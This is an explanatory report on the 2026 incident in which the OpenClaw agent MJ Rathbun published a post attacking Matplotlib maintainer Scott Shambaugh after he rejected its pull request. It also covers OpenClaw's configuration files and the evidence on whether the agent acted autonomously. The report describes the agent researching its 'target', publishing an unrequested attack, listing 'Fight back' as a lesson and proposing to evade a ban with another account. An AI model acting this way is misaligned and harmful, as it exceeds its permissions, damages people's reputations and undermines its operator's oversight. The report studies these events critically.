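# Reputational attacks by AI agents on open-source maintainers after the Matplotlib incident

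## Why do AI agents and open-source maintainers come into conflict?

Open-source software is software that anyone may read, copy, change and share the code of. Much of it depends on volunteers, who decide in public which changes from strangers to accept. AI systems propose a growing share of those changes, and some of these systems run for long periods unsupervised. In February 2026, one such system, under the name MJ Rathbun, published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who reviews code for the Python plotting library Matplotlib, after he rejected its code. A reputational attack is a public text like this one, meant to lower a named person's standing in order to punish or pressure them.

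### How a project takes in code

A maintainer is a person, often a volunteer, who reviews and decides on changes to an open-source project. Many projects keep their code on GitHub, a hosting site where anyone with an account can open an issue, which is a public note that reports a bug or suggests an improvement. To address an issue, a contributor copies the code, edits the copy and opens a pull request, which is a public proposal to change the project's code. Automated tests usually run on the change. A maintainer then reads it, decides whether it solves the problem and whether the project wants it, asks for any corrections, and either merges it into the project or closes the request. GitHub invented the pull request, and as MacManus (2026) notes in *PRs NOT Welcome*, the default for 18 years has been to let anyone open one.

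The exchange stays online, so any visitor can see who submitted the change, who closed it and what reason the reviewer gave. Shambaugh's GitHub username is his first and last name run together, so his name appears on the rejections he writes.

Contributors also have an incentive to get code into well-known projects, including projects they have never used. Neil (2026), a maintainer, calls accepted contributions "a kind of currency" in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*. GitHub shows contributors' pictures on a project's page and charts each user's activity on their profile, and recruiters look at both.

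Open-source projects typically have few people to deal with AI agents. In a talk that Brockmeier reports in *Open source security in spite of AI* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, said the median project has one maintainer. Many maintainers work in their spare time, and burnout was common among them before AI became a factor.

### Matplotlib and the good first issue

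Matplotlib is the standard library for drawing charts in Python. Shambaugh reports about 130 million downloads a month in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a post on his blog, The Shamblog. A mistake that its volunteer reviewers miss can therefore reach a great many computers. By February 2026, the project already required a human in the loop, a person who understands, checks and answers for each contribution.

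Like many projects, Matplotlib marks some small tasks as "good first issues" and sets them aside to help newcomers learn how to contribute. A maintainer could often finish one in less time than it takes to guide a beginner through it, so the project gains little from the code itself unless the beginner stays. Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain the database query engine Apache DataFusion, used to put new contributors first because the project needed help and because helping people learn was "an investment in the community", as Lamb (2026) writes in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*.

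When an agent completes such a task, the project gets its small improvement, but no newcomer gets the practice. MJ Rathbun's pull request answered an issue with this label, as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out the day after the attack (Willison, 2026). To an agent the label marks an easy task, but the project uses it to help newcomers learn to contribute.

Reserving good first issues for people may now be less worthwhile. Lamb himself now thinks open source matters much less as a way to learn programming, because AI tools teach faster than overworked maintainers can. But people still have to do these issues themselves to learn from them.

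### Code became cheap and review did not

The effort of writing a change used to limit how many changes arrived, and it gave the reviewer some evidence of good faith. Someone who had learned a project's code and procedures well enough to propose a change had shown commitment, and Lamb felt he owed that person a careful reply. A language model removes most of the effort of writing a change, but the reviewer still has to read it.

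Curl ran into this problem earlier than most projects. Its bug bounty paid outsiders for reporting security flaws, from $500 for minor flaws up to $10,000 for critical ones. Reviewing these reports takes up maintainers' time, just as reviewing pull requests does. Stenberg estimated that about one report in six had once described a real flaw. Brockmeier records that the rate fell to one in 20 or 30 as AI-written reports came in. A report from May 2025 described a new attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a web protocol, and included output from a debugging tool. The function it named did not exist in curl, and the debugging session was fake. Stenberg said he spent far too long on it.

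He tried several remedies. A form asking reporters to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports, but then people stopped admitting to it. Bans did little because a banned user could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. In January 2026 curl gave up on the bounty, which shut down fully on 1 February.

Coding agents were adding to the pull request load over the same period. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), a study of the repairs that follow agents' code, cites a dataset of nearly a million agent pull requests from 2025 across more than 100,000 popular GitHub repositories. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that in one group of projects, the share of commits (recorded code changes) showing signs of AI authorship, excluding conventional bots, rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% by March 2026. The attack on Shambaugh happened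 during that rise.

The share has kept growing. Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, a tracker of public GitHub activity, found marks of an agent on 21% of the pull requests in its sample at the end of October 2026. Such counts miss AI-written code that carries no mark, and contributors often don't disclose it. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined submissions that maintainers had flagged as "slop", meaning low-quality generated work, and found that contributors had disclosed using AI in 14% of them. Maintainers rarely merged these pull requests and typically closed them within three days, mostly without giving a reason. That is a sensible way to save time, but a contributor who did put in the work, and whom a maintainer misjudges, may never learn why their pull request was closed.

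At DataFusion, open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer of 2026 to 500 by mid-October, and one account opened 12 in under three hours. Lamb, who gives these figures in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, still sees a lot of AI-generated code that is correct but solves the wrong problem, or a problem nobody has. Automated tests are little help with that because the code works, so somebody who knows the project has to ask whether anyone needs it. When Lamb comments, he often gets what look like unedited AI replies within minutes, and he doubts that the contributor learns any more from the exchange than he does.

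Better models have eased part of this. Curl reopened its reporting channel on HackerOne in March 2026, and Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem. Confirmed vulnerabilities made up 15 to 16% of reports, the same as before AI or slightly more, but reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. By May the team was getting more than one a day, and Stenberg said he was working more than he ever had (excerpted in Willison, 2026). A good report needs an answer and usually a fix, so higher quality can mean more work for maintainers.

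Some maintainers still welcome AI contributions. Miguel de Icaza estimates that about 80% of the pull requests to his terminal library SwiftTerm involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he says they went from flatly wrong to roughly right within a year, and he treats each one as proof that a user hit a real problem. He has AI tools review a patch before he reads it himself. His experience suggests that conflict over AI code is not inevitable, though he grants that his way of reviewing is hard to scale up in projects whose few maintainers are already overworked. The largest projects seem to be the worst affected. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey in which maintainers of the largest projects ranked burnout as their top concern.

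### What an agent adds

In most of these cases, a person used an AI tool and then submitted the result themselves. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can take actions such as submitting code or publishing web pages. A plain chatbot returns text and stops, whereas an agent's software runs the command the model wrote, feeds the result back to the model and prompts it for the next step, repeating this until the task is done or something stops it.

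OpenClaw is free software that lets people run a persistent AI agent on their own machines with a model they choose. The person who sets up and runs an agent is its operator. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week experiment in making six OpenClaw agents fail, and describes how the software is set up. The operator installs a program that links the model to chat apps, tools, memory and a scheduler. On first launch, the operator names the agent and gives it a personality in a short dialogue. The program saves the answers in plain-text files and gives their contents to the model each time the model runs.

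One of these files is SOUL.md, a plain-text file that gives an OpenClaw agent its personality and that the agent may edit. The standard version in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* includes the instruction "Have opinions" and ends by inviting the agent to update the file as it learns who it is, though the agent should tell the user about any change. For operators who find the result bland, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* provides a prompt they can paste in to have the agent rewrite the file with instructions to hold strong opinions and stop hedging.

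Other files serve as memory. A language model keeps nothing between sessions, so the agent writes daily notes and a longer-term record to use in later ones. If the agent makes a note of something that went wrong on Monday, it can still affect what the agent does on Wednesday.

The tools let the agent read and write files, run commands, browse the web and use online accounts. Shapira and colleagues note that an OpenClaw agent on a personal computer can by default reach all the files, passwords and services on the machine. The agent has its own folder, but OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* page warns that the folder is "not a hard sandbox" and that commands can reach outside it unless the operator turns on isolation. An agent with a GitHub login can open pull requests just as a person can.

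An OpenClaw agent also doesn't need a person to start each step. By default, the software runs a "heartbeat" every 30 minutes (every hour with some kinds of login) that prompts the model to check a to-do file and act on whatever needs attention. Even without a to-do file, the software keeps prompting the model on schedule and leaves it to choose its own next step. According to OpenClaw's documentation, heartbeats run at all hours unless the operator sets quiet hours. Operators can also schedule tasks for fixed times.

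Written instructions are the main safeguard against such an agent posting publicly without permission. The default instructions in OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* tell the agent to ask before sending emails, tweets or public posts. A model may not follow that instruction, and the operator or the agent can delete it. The same file lists "commit and push your own changes" as work that needs no permission. If GitHub automatically builds a website from a repository, pushing a change also publishes it, so the two instructions can conflict.

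All this makes unsupervised action possible, but not necessarily common. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested rarely used the scheduling features to pursue goals on their own. They tended to return to their operators for detailed instructions, even when told to act alone. The scheduler was buggy for part of the study, which may explain some of this behavior, but the pattern held after an update on 10 February. Six agents in a laboratory are a small sample, and operators can instruct their agents to act more independently.

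Many people were experimenting with AI agents in early 2026. Moltbook, a social network only for AI agents, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks. Shambaugh wrote on The Shamblog on 12 February that OpenClaw and Moltbook had both been released about two weeks earlier. Until then, he said, Matplotlib's trouble had come from people pasting in AI output, but agents were now appearing that seemed to act entirely by themselves. He described operators who start an agent and come back a week later to see what it has been doing.

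Rejecting an agent's code is different from rejecting a person's. A reviewer can ask a person who pastes in code to explain it, and that person usually has a reputation to protect. There may be nobody reading the replies to an agent's account. The agent can also look up the reviewer's name and past work with the same tools it used to write the code, and it can publish what it writes about them.

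## What happened between MJ Rathbun and Scott Shambaugh?

MJ Rathbun opened pull request 31132 on Matplotlib on 10 February 2026, and Shambaugh closed it the same day. The agent published its attack on him on 11 February and apologized later that day. Its operator shut it down the following week.

The agent's GitHub account was called crabby-rathbun. Mary Jane Rathbun was a Smithsonian zoologist who specialized in crustaceans, and OpenClaw uses crabs and lobsters in its branding. Willison noticed a string of crustacean emoji on the account's profile. Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026) dates the account to 31 January and says the profile offered to search scientific code for small bugs and tasks, though the page is machine-written and gets some details wrong. The agent also blogged about its work on its website.

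### The change to the code

The pull request addressed issue 31130, which proposed replacing one NumPy function with another. NumPy is the Python library for arrays of numbers that Matplotlib depends on. The function to be replaced, `np.column_stack`, places lists of numbers side by side as the columns of a table. Given the lists [1, 2, 3] and [4, 5, 6], it produces the rows [1, 4], [2, 5] and [3, 6]. NumPy normally stores a table row by row, so it has to alternate between the lists, writing the numbers into memory in the order 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6.

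The replacement, `np.vstack().T`, produces the same table with less work. `np.vstack` stacks the lists as rows, so NumPy can copy each one in a single block, first 1, 2, 3 and then 4, 5, 6. The `.T` then swaps rows and columns without moving any numbers, because NumPy only changes the order in which it reads them.

In the issue's benchmark, the time for one call fell from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. The agent called this a 36% speedup, but 36% is the reduction in time. Speed, measured in calls per second, rose by about 57%, so the agent slightly understated the result. A second benchmark in the issue, for arrays that NumPy first had to stretch to a common shape, showed a 24% reduction in time. Both savings are tiny in absolute terms. At 7.45 microseconds saved per call, a program would need about 134,000 calls to save one second.

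Shambaugh, not the agent, had found the improvement, written up the issue, described the solution and run the benchmarks. He says on The Shamblog that this took him longer than making the change would have. A contributor still had to find the places in Matplotlib where the swap was safe.

Rathbun's *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), a post on the agent's website dated 10 February, describes writing a script that replaced all 52 uses of `np.column_stack` across 20 files. The agent submitted this incorrect first version without testing it locally, and Matplotlib's automated build failed almost immediately.

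The two functions give the same result only when every input is a simple list. One of the 52 places combined a table of 19 rows and three columns with a list of 19 numbers. `np.column_stack` adds the list as a fourth column. `np.vstack` treats it as a row of 19 numbers and can't stack it with rows of three, so the program stops with an error. The pull request's description, which wrxd excerpts in *Matplotlib Performance Optimization*, places the failure in colors.py.

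The agent cut the change back to nine replacements in four files, and the build passed. When it later wrote about the dispute, it described three replacements, in the files for lines, paths and patches (filled shapes).

In its post on the failed build, the agent draws some sensible lessons, such as testing before submitting and making small changes, but it wrongly lists `np.vstack().T` as the replacement when both inputs are tables. Two tables of 19 rows and three columns should combine into one with 19 rows and six columns, but the agent's version gives three rows and 38 columns. A reviewer helping a newcomer would probably have caught this, and the newcomer would have learned something about arrays.

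### Why Shambaugh closed it

Shambaugh closed the pull request on Tuesday 10 February without criticizing the code. In a short comment quoted by Longterm Wiki, he wrote that the contributor was an OpenClaw agent according to its own website, and that the issue was "intended for human contributors".

Writing later on The Shamblog, Shambaugh cited Matplotlib's human-in-the-loop rule and the purpose of good first issues. He said that the effort of teaching newcomers through these issues was wasted on an agent.

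In further discussion, the maintainers decided that the performance gain was too fragile and machine-dependent to justify merging the change, whoever submitted it. This supports the decision to close the pull request but can't have been the reason for it, because they reached this view later.

One reader of The Shamblog objected that the two explanations conflict. The reader argued that a person who did the task would also have had their work rejected, and that Shambaugh could have avoided the dispute by rejecting the code on technical grounds. Another reader replied that a person would at least have got feedback to learn from. The objection has some merit as a criticism of the issue, which offered beginners a task that turned out not to be worth doing, but it is weaker as a criticism of closing the pull request, because nobody had yet found the technical problem.

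### The attack post, claim by claim

The agent responded with a post of about 1,100 words titled *Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story*. According to Longterm Wiki, the post appeared 30 to 40 minutes after the pull request was closed. That fits the agent's statement that it went from submitting the code to a public battle within two hours. The operator later said he had neither started the post nor read it before it went up, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

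Some of the post was accurate. Shambaugh had closed the pull request for a reason other than the quality of the code. The agent had also searched his record and counted at least seven performance improvements that Matplotlib had accepted from him, including a 25% speedup. He does work on performance, and this issue was an example.

The agent used these facts to accuse Shambaugh of hypocrisy, pointing out that his 25% speedup had been merged while its 36% speedup had not. But he objected to an agent doing a task meant for a beginner, not to performance work. Shambaugh had also measured the 36% himself. The two percentages are a poor guide to which change was worth more, because a large saving in code that rarely runs can matter less than a small saving in code that runs constantly.

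Other claims were misleading. The agent denied that the request was closed because it "broke anything", which was true of the later version, but the first version had broken the build. The agent also wrote that Shambaugh had decided AI agents weren't welcome as contributors, as if this were a personal whim, when he was applying the project's existing human-in-the-loop rule, which allowed people to use AI to write code.

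The agent then guessed at Shambaugh's motives. It wrote that its code had threatened him, that he had "lashed out", and that he was protecting a "little fiefdom". It first presented this as what it thought had happened, but soon stated it as fact: "It's insecurity, plain and simple." It had no evidence of what he felt, and his actions suggest otherwise. He had spent extra time writing up the work for a stranger to do, which is unlikely behavior for someone afraid of losing it.

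The post also attributes an invented thought to Shambaugh in quotation marks, "If an AI can do this, what's my value?", though he had said nothing of the kind when he closed the request. A reader of the whole post might take the line as rhetoric, but someone who saw it quoted elsewhere could easily think he had said it. Shambaugh wrote on The Shamblog that the post presented hallucinated details as truth and ignored the context. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026), which dates the incident to 11 February, also notes that he disputed some of the claims.

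The agent also looked beyond GitHub, using personal information from the wider internet to argue that Shambaugh was "better than this". According to Longterm Wiki, the post mentioned his blog and his hobby projects, including computer models of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical device. This information wasn't secret or embarrassing, and it had no bearing on the pull request.

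The post's one argument worth answering was that projects should judge code on its merits, whoever or whatever wrote it. Many maintainers might agree for an urgent bug fix, but the argument works badly for a good first issue, which is meant to teach somebody. This change also failed on its merits.

The agent returned to the pull request and posted a comment addressed to Shambaugh with a link to the attack. It wrote, "Judge the code, not the coder," and added that his prejudice was hurting Matplotlib. The comment showed the accusation to the other maintainers and anyone else following the thread.

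### "Two Hours of War"

A second post from 11 February, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), is a work log of the dispute. It follows much the same format as the post about the failed build, with sections on what the agent did, what it learned and what it would do next. Under the heading "Counterattack", the agent lists writing a "scathing" post, publishing it, linking to it from the closed pull request and making it a permanent public record.

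The log includes the commands the agent ran. Under the label "Research the target", one command fetched Shambaugh's GitHub profile and another searched for the issues and pull requests he had opened in Matplotlib. Anyone could run these searches of public information in a few seconds. Reading the results and writing them up as a case against somebody used to be the harder part, and the agent did that too.

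It drew four lessons:

- Gatekeeping is real, and some contributors will block AI submissions whatever their technical merit.
- "Research is weaponizable", because a person's past contributions can be used to show hypocrisy.
- Public records matter, because blog posts document bad behavior permanently.
- "Fight back", and don't accept discrimination quietly.

A day earlier, the agent's lessons had been about testing code and the shapes of arrays. The new log records the attack as matter-of-factly as it records minor technical trouble, such as a command that wouldn't run without its full path. The agent planned to watch whether Shambaugh responds or "doubles down", and to consider appealing to Matplotlib's other maintainers. It also planned to keep contributing to open source and to document future incidents to build a case for "AI contributor rights".

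This log is the best evidence that the first post was a reputational attack, because in it the agent calls the post a counterattack and describes a person's history as something to use as a weapon. Without the log, the post could be read as an overheated complaint from a disappointed contributor. Shambaugh believes the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the code. The planned appeal to other maintainers fits that, but "fight back" sounds more like retaliation, and the agent may have been doing both.

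A language model's account of its own reasons may not match whatever produced its behavior, so the log is more reliable on what the agent did than on why. Other people saw both the attack post and the comment linking to it.

### The apology

Matplotlib's developers objected in the thread, and Shambaugh wrote the agent a long reply. The agent then published an apology on Wednesday 11 February, which Longterm Wiki lists as *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*. The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026) reports that the apology opened with "I crossed a line" and acknowledged that the agent had violated the project's Code of Conduct. NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected* reports that the agent also promised to respect project norms. In the pull request thread, the agent told Shambaugh that its earlier response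 had been "inappropriate and personal", according to Longterm Wiki's transcription.

The apology came less than a day after the lesson about fighting back. Earlier on 11 February, according to Longterm Wiki, the agent had also suggested getting around a ban by closing and reopening from a different account. The Register could not tell whether the agent or its operator had written the apology. If the agent did, it was most likely responding to whatever it had most recently read, attacking after a rejection and apologising after criticism of the attack. In that case, the apology is little evidence of how the agent would have handled its next rejection.

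On 12 February, the day Shambaugh published his first account, Willison found the agent still "running riot" across a set of open-source projects and blogging as it went. The agent remained active around the clock until the morning of Friday 13 February. The following week, Shambaugh wrote on The Shamblog that it was still trying to submit code to various projects.

By then the story had spread well beyond GitHub, and the technology site Ars Technica had published and withdrawn an article that attributed invented quotations to Shambaugh.

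### Did the attack post come down?

Most reports say MJ Rathbun's post about Scott Shambaugh was later taken down. The Register reported this on 12 February but said it was unclear whether the agent, its operator or GitHub had removed it. NDTV also reports the removal. *The incredibly strange behavior of MJ Rathbun*, a post on the community forum of the security company Sysdig, says the same and links to a surviving copy. Longterm Wiki is less certain and says the post was "removed or renamed".

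Shambaugh's account is harder to reconcile with the post's removal. On 13 February he wrote that commenters tended to side with the agent when someone had linked them directly to its blog, and he gave no sign that the post was gone. He may have been thinking of comments made before the removal, or of readers who had found a copy.

A broken link could also explain some of the confusion. According to *Two Hours of War*, the agent's first comment on the pull request gave the wrong web address, so the agent deleted the comment and posted a corrected one. It had also saved the attack post in two folders because it was unsure which layout its website used. Someone with the wrong address could have found an empty page while the post was still up elsewhere. This is a guess, and it would not explain why several outlets independently reported that the post had been removed, if they checked for themselves.

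The Register could not find the post at its address by 12 February. Nobody has established who removed it or when.

Taking the page down would not have erased the text, because the website was stored in a GitHub repository, which keeps earlier versions of its files. The Register could still open the commit that added the post. The agent's comment also stayed in the Matplotlib thread, with its accusation of prejudice and a link that no longer worked.

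### The shutdown

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment. He told Shambaugh he was sorry if the experiment had personally harmed him. Shambaugh asked him to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep its account online as a public record.

The Decoder says the operator let the agent run for six days after the attack post, which would put the end at about 17 February, though the exact date is uncertain. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reported that by 21 February the agent's GitHub profile said it would "cease all activity indefinitely". The farewell, addressed to the agent, also read "things got messy, and I have to let you go now".

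The operator deleted the virtual machine the agent ran on and a rented server, which he said made the agent's internal structure unrecoverable. Shambaugh had publicly asked to see the history of the agent's SOUL.md file, to learn whether a person or the agent had written the instructions behind the attack. The operator published one version of the file. Unless he kept a backup, the earlier versions were deleted with the virtual machine.

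## Did the agent act on its own, and does it matter?

The operator deleted the machine that ran MJ Rathbun, so the main evidence on whether he ordered the attack is the agent's public activity on GitHub, his anonymous post, and the one version of SOUL.md that he published. Together, these make it more likely than not that nobody told the agent to attack Shambaugh. But the operator had told it to blog about its work and to stop asking him how to respond to people.

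### The activity log

On 13 February Shambaugh asked readers of The Shamblog for statistics on when the agent was active. Robert Lehmann sent him a spreadsheet that showed how to collect them, and Shambaugh used the method to gather a fuller set. He found activity at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. He reports on the blog that the agent published the attack post eight hours into this period and continued for another 51.

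Nobody works at regular intervals for 59 hours without sleep, so software was almost certainly running the account. Shambaugh goes further and treats the log as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously when it published the post. The log can't show that, because it covers only the account's GitHub activity and would look the same if an operator had sent a one-line instruction through a chat app.

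Shambaugh also plotted the agent's activity by time of day. That didn't help much, because the agent was often replying to other people, and he thinks its busy hours mostly reflect when American users were online.

Settling whether the agent acted on its own would require the operator's messages with the agent and the full text the model received just before it wrote the post, but Shambaugh had neither.

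### The operator's account

The operator's post appeared on the agent's website about a week after the attack. Método Viral's *Autonomous agents and online harassment in the AI era*, which carries reporting by MIT Technology Review, treats it as genuine because whoever published it had access to the agent's GitHub account. The author gave no identifying details and did not respond when the magazine tried to contact them.

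The agent also had access to the account, but Shambaugh thinks a person wrote this post. It rambles and has spelling mistakes. Its apostrophes are curly where the agent's are straight, which suggests the writer pasted the text in from a word processor. So the operator probably did write it, though he may not have told the truth.

The operator called the project a "social experiment". The agent's job was to find bugs in science-related open-source projects, fix them and open pull requests. He had it create and manage its own scheduled tasks, which used GitHub's command-line tool to check for mentions, find projects, change their code and respond to issues. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected his personal data. He also switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. This makes it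 harder to tell which model wrote the attack post, and would have made misuse harder for any of the companies to notice.

The operator also told the agent to build a website and to blog frequently about its work, what it could improve and its dealings with people on GitHub. He wanted to read the blog instead of getting messages. So before the agent contacted Matplotlib, it had a place to publish and a standing instruction to write about exchanges like the one with Shambaugh. It is therefore not very surprising that it wrote a post about the rejection, but the instruction doesn't explain why the post was an attack.

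The agent's operator said most of his messages were five to ten words long, such as "any blog updates?" and "respond how you want". When the agent told him about a comment on a pull request, he usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". So the agent was checking with him at least some of the time, and he told it not to. If it reported the Matplotlib rejection and got this reply, he didn't order the attack, but he did give up his chance to prevent it. The passages Shambaugh quotes don't show whether that happened.

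One sentence in the operator's account contradicts the rest. He writes that he did not instruct the agent to attack Shambaugh's GitHub profile, then "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", and then that he did not review the post before it went up. Read literally, the second statement is an admission, but he probably left out a "not" by mistake. The statements before and after it are denials, "or how to respond" reads more naturally after a negative, and he says elsewhere that he left replies to the agent.

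The operator says that when the agent told him about the negative feedback, he replied only "you should act more professional". The agent gave a slightly different account in a GitHub comment posted before the operator came forward, mentioning guidance to "work out issues with maintainers" and "not waste tokens arguing" (tokens are the units of text that AI companies charge for). It said this guidance came after the Matplotlib dispute, which supports the operator's account of the order of events. But the wording differs, so either the agent garbled the message or the operator told it more than he admits. The comment also gives a confused account of who deployed the agent, and Shambaugh advises against relying on it much.

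The operator did not explain why he kept the agent running for six days after the attack. He said he had heard about the negative feedback, so he knew something had gone wrong even if he hadn't read the post.

### The instructions in SOUL.md

The SOUL.md file that the operator published is short and written in plain English. It contains no jailbreak (a prompt designed to get a model past its safety training) and no instruction to harm anyone. The blogger Theahura, whom Shambaugh quotes on The Shamblog, called it "a very tame configuration".

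A lot of the text comes from OpenClaw. The file *soul.rs* in RustyClaw, a similar agent program, contains a version of OpenClaw's early default file with an extra section on learning. Other lines closely match the "Molty prompt", a rewriting prompt in OpenClaw's personality guide.

| Line in MJ Rathbun's file | Closest OpenClaw text | How it could have contributed |
|---|---|---|
| "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" | Default: "You're becoming someone." | A rejection looks more like an insult |
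| "Have strong opinions." | Molty prompt, almost word for word | Guesses about motive become flat statements |
| "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." | None | A rejection counts as bullying, to be resisted |
| "Call things out." | Molty prompt, about the user's own mistakes | The agent applies it to strangers |
| "Champion Free Speech." | None | Publishing looks like a matter of principle |
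| "Everything else is fair game." | None; the default lists boundaries | There is less reason to stop and ask |

The line about bullying, which begins "Don't stand down", is the closest thing in the file to an instruction to retaliate. Closing a pull request isn't bullying, but an agent given that line could easily interpret it that way. After the attack, the agent listed a similar idea, "Fight back", among its lessons.

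MJ Rathbun's file also leaves out the early default's list of boundaries, which may matter as much as what the file contains. The list included an instruction to be careful with anything public and the line "When in doubt, ask before acting externally." *An interview with the creator of OpenClaw* (Skills421, 2026) reproduced part of the template on 12 February, including the last boundary, so the default probably still had the list at the time of the attack. In its place, MJ Rathbun's file has a single section, "The Only Real Rule", which forbids the agent from being an asshole or leaking private information and permits everything else.

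The Molty prompt may explain how the boundaries disappeared. One of its instructions is to delete every rule that sounds corporate or could appear in an employee handbook. "Ask before acting externally" is such a rule. An operator who only wanted a funnier agent could have removed its caution about public posts without noticing. OpenClaw's default AGENTS.md also has a rule about asking first, but this operator was telling his agent not to ask.

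The changed pronouns suggest that a model rewrote some of MJ Rathbun's file. For answers that fit in one sentence, the Molty prompt has "one sentence is what I get", and the file has "one sentence is what you get!" The line about doing something dumb also changed from the user's voice to the agent's. A person could have made these edits too, and "Your a scientific programming God!" and "1st ammendment" look like a person's mistakes. The file is probably a mixture of human and model writing.

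This also may not have been the file the agent was using when it wrote the attack. 蚁工厂 (2026), a technology blogger on the Chinese social network Weibo, shared the Molty prompt on the afternoon of 11 February and described it as the latest from OpenClaw's author. If the prompt was only a day or two old, the operator must have adopted it almost immediately for it to have shaped the attack. Otherwise, he published a later version of the file, and outsiders don't know what the earlier one said.

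The lines on standing down and free speech aren't in the Molty prompt and could be older. The operator said he didn't know which version of the agent had introduced or changed them. He said he had connected the agent to Moltbook early on and assumed that some of its files had gradually changed there. Users of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, quoted and argued over this explanation. One thought it sounded like an excuse, and pointed out that he was calling the project an experiment without tracking changes to the configuration.

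The published SOUL.md can't be everything the model was working from. According to Shambaugh's first post on The Shamblog, the agent said on its website that its mission was to "bootstrap my existence by creating value through code", but nothing like that appears in the file. The agent also ignored the file's instructions "Brevity is mandatory" and "Don't be an asshole" when it wrote 1,100 words about Shambaugh.

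### Shambaugh's three explanations

After reading the operator's account, Shambaugh gave his odds for three explanations on The Shamblog:

- Autonomous operation, 75%. The agent wrote the attack post, and the operator did not instruct, review or approve it.
- Direction by the operator, 20%. He told the agent to write the post, or saw it happening and approved.
- A human posing as an AI, 5%. A person wrote the post, or prompted a chatbot for it by hand.

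Much of his evidence for autonomy suggests only that the work was done by an AI rather than a person posing as one. The blog already existed, and the agent did everything through GitHub's command-line tool. The research and two posts of about 1,000 words each came too quickly for a person to have produced them. The posts also have many habits typical of AI writing, such as em-dashes, bold text and short lead-in questions. All of this would be equally true if the operator had typed an order and let the agent carry it out.

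The evidence on whether the operator ordered the attack is thinner. The operator denies giving an order, and the agent said that corrective guidance came only afterwards. There was little reason to expect the post to go viral, which makes a publicity stunt less likely. The agent apologized and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the operator were trolling. SOUL.md could also have led the agent to attack without an order. Shambaugh adds that the post stayed up after the apology, which suggests that the operator wasn't around. That point is weak, because The Register could no longer find the post at its address on 12 February.

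The operator may have ordered the attack. Shambaugh notes that the operator is anonymous, gave only a half-hearted apology, and could have made up both his story and the SOUL.md. The operator was able to message the agent throughout the 59 hours, and he might have wanted attention or enjoyed trolling. Someone could also have profited from the publicity, since a cryptocurrency called RATHBUN was created within an hour or two of the story taking off on Hacker News. Shambaugh suspects opportunistic outsiders created it, and because it appeared after the story had spread, it is weak evidence of a plan beforehand.

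The case for a human impostor is that nothing like this had happened before and that people often pretend to be bots. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study estimating that people posing as agents produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook. But writing a few posts on Moltbook is much easier than posing as an agent on GitHub around the clock. It is more plausible that an agent ran the account and a person wrote one post. The activity log doesn't rule this out, though the style of the post is evidence against it.

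Shambaugh also describes two versions of the autonomous explanation, without giving separate odds. In one, the operator wrote a combative SOUL.md more or less as published, and the attack was a predictable result of his negligence. The human-looking mistakes fit this version, and the operator has a reason to play down his part. The file also includes an instruction for the agent to notify the user of any change, so he should have known about edits he hadn't made. In the other version, the agent edited the file repeatedly and its character drifted. The default file includes an invitation to make such edits, many of the lines look AI-written, and the operator says he did little steering.

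Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator supplied several lines, the agent added some of its own, and the operator supervised it only loosely. The Molty prompt reduces the need to explain the lines by gradual drift, because a single rewrite at the operator's request would account for most of those that sound like AI. Only "Don't stand down", "Champion Free Speech" and a few others would remain unexplained, and the free-speech line contains one of the misspellings.

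### The skeptics

When the security writer Bruce Schneier linked to the story, several of his readers rejected the word "autonomous". Daniel Feenberg, commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), wrote, "We don't know it is 'autonomous' unless we see the prompt." Another commenter thought that one man had prompted the code and the rant, then generated the behavioral instructions as false evidence. A third, Winter, replied that everyone with real experience of OpenClaw considered the events technically possible. Winter is right about the software's capabilities, but Feenberg was asking how this operator had used it.

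There is some anecdotal evidence of agents taking public action unasked. A programmer on Hacker News described running Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a loop with simple instructions. When told to write software libraries, it tried to publish them to public package registries. A book project led to marketing copy and emails to editors. This is very different from attacking someone, but it does show an agent extending a task into public action that nobody had requested.

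Évelyne, a reader of The Shamblog, thought the attack's tone was very different from that of the agent's other posts. She suggested that the operator was role-playing through the agent, took its rejection personally and prompted the retaliation. The tone did change, but the rejection was also a new kind of event for the agent, and its second post on the dispute kept the blog's usual format.

Before the operator came forward, Gizmodo's *It’s Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* concluded that someone had directed the agent to churn out hyperbolic blog posts, and that a careless individual was to blame. It drew on "Today's Topic", a post already on the agent's blog that was a template with blanks to fill in, including "The key insight was that [main point]". The operator's account supports much of this, because he did tell the agent to blog frequently and reflect on its work.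 Nothing Gizmodo quotes from the template is about attacking people, but the template may explain why the agent wrote up the dispute as a list of lessons.

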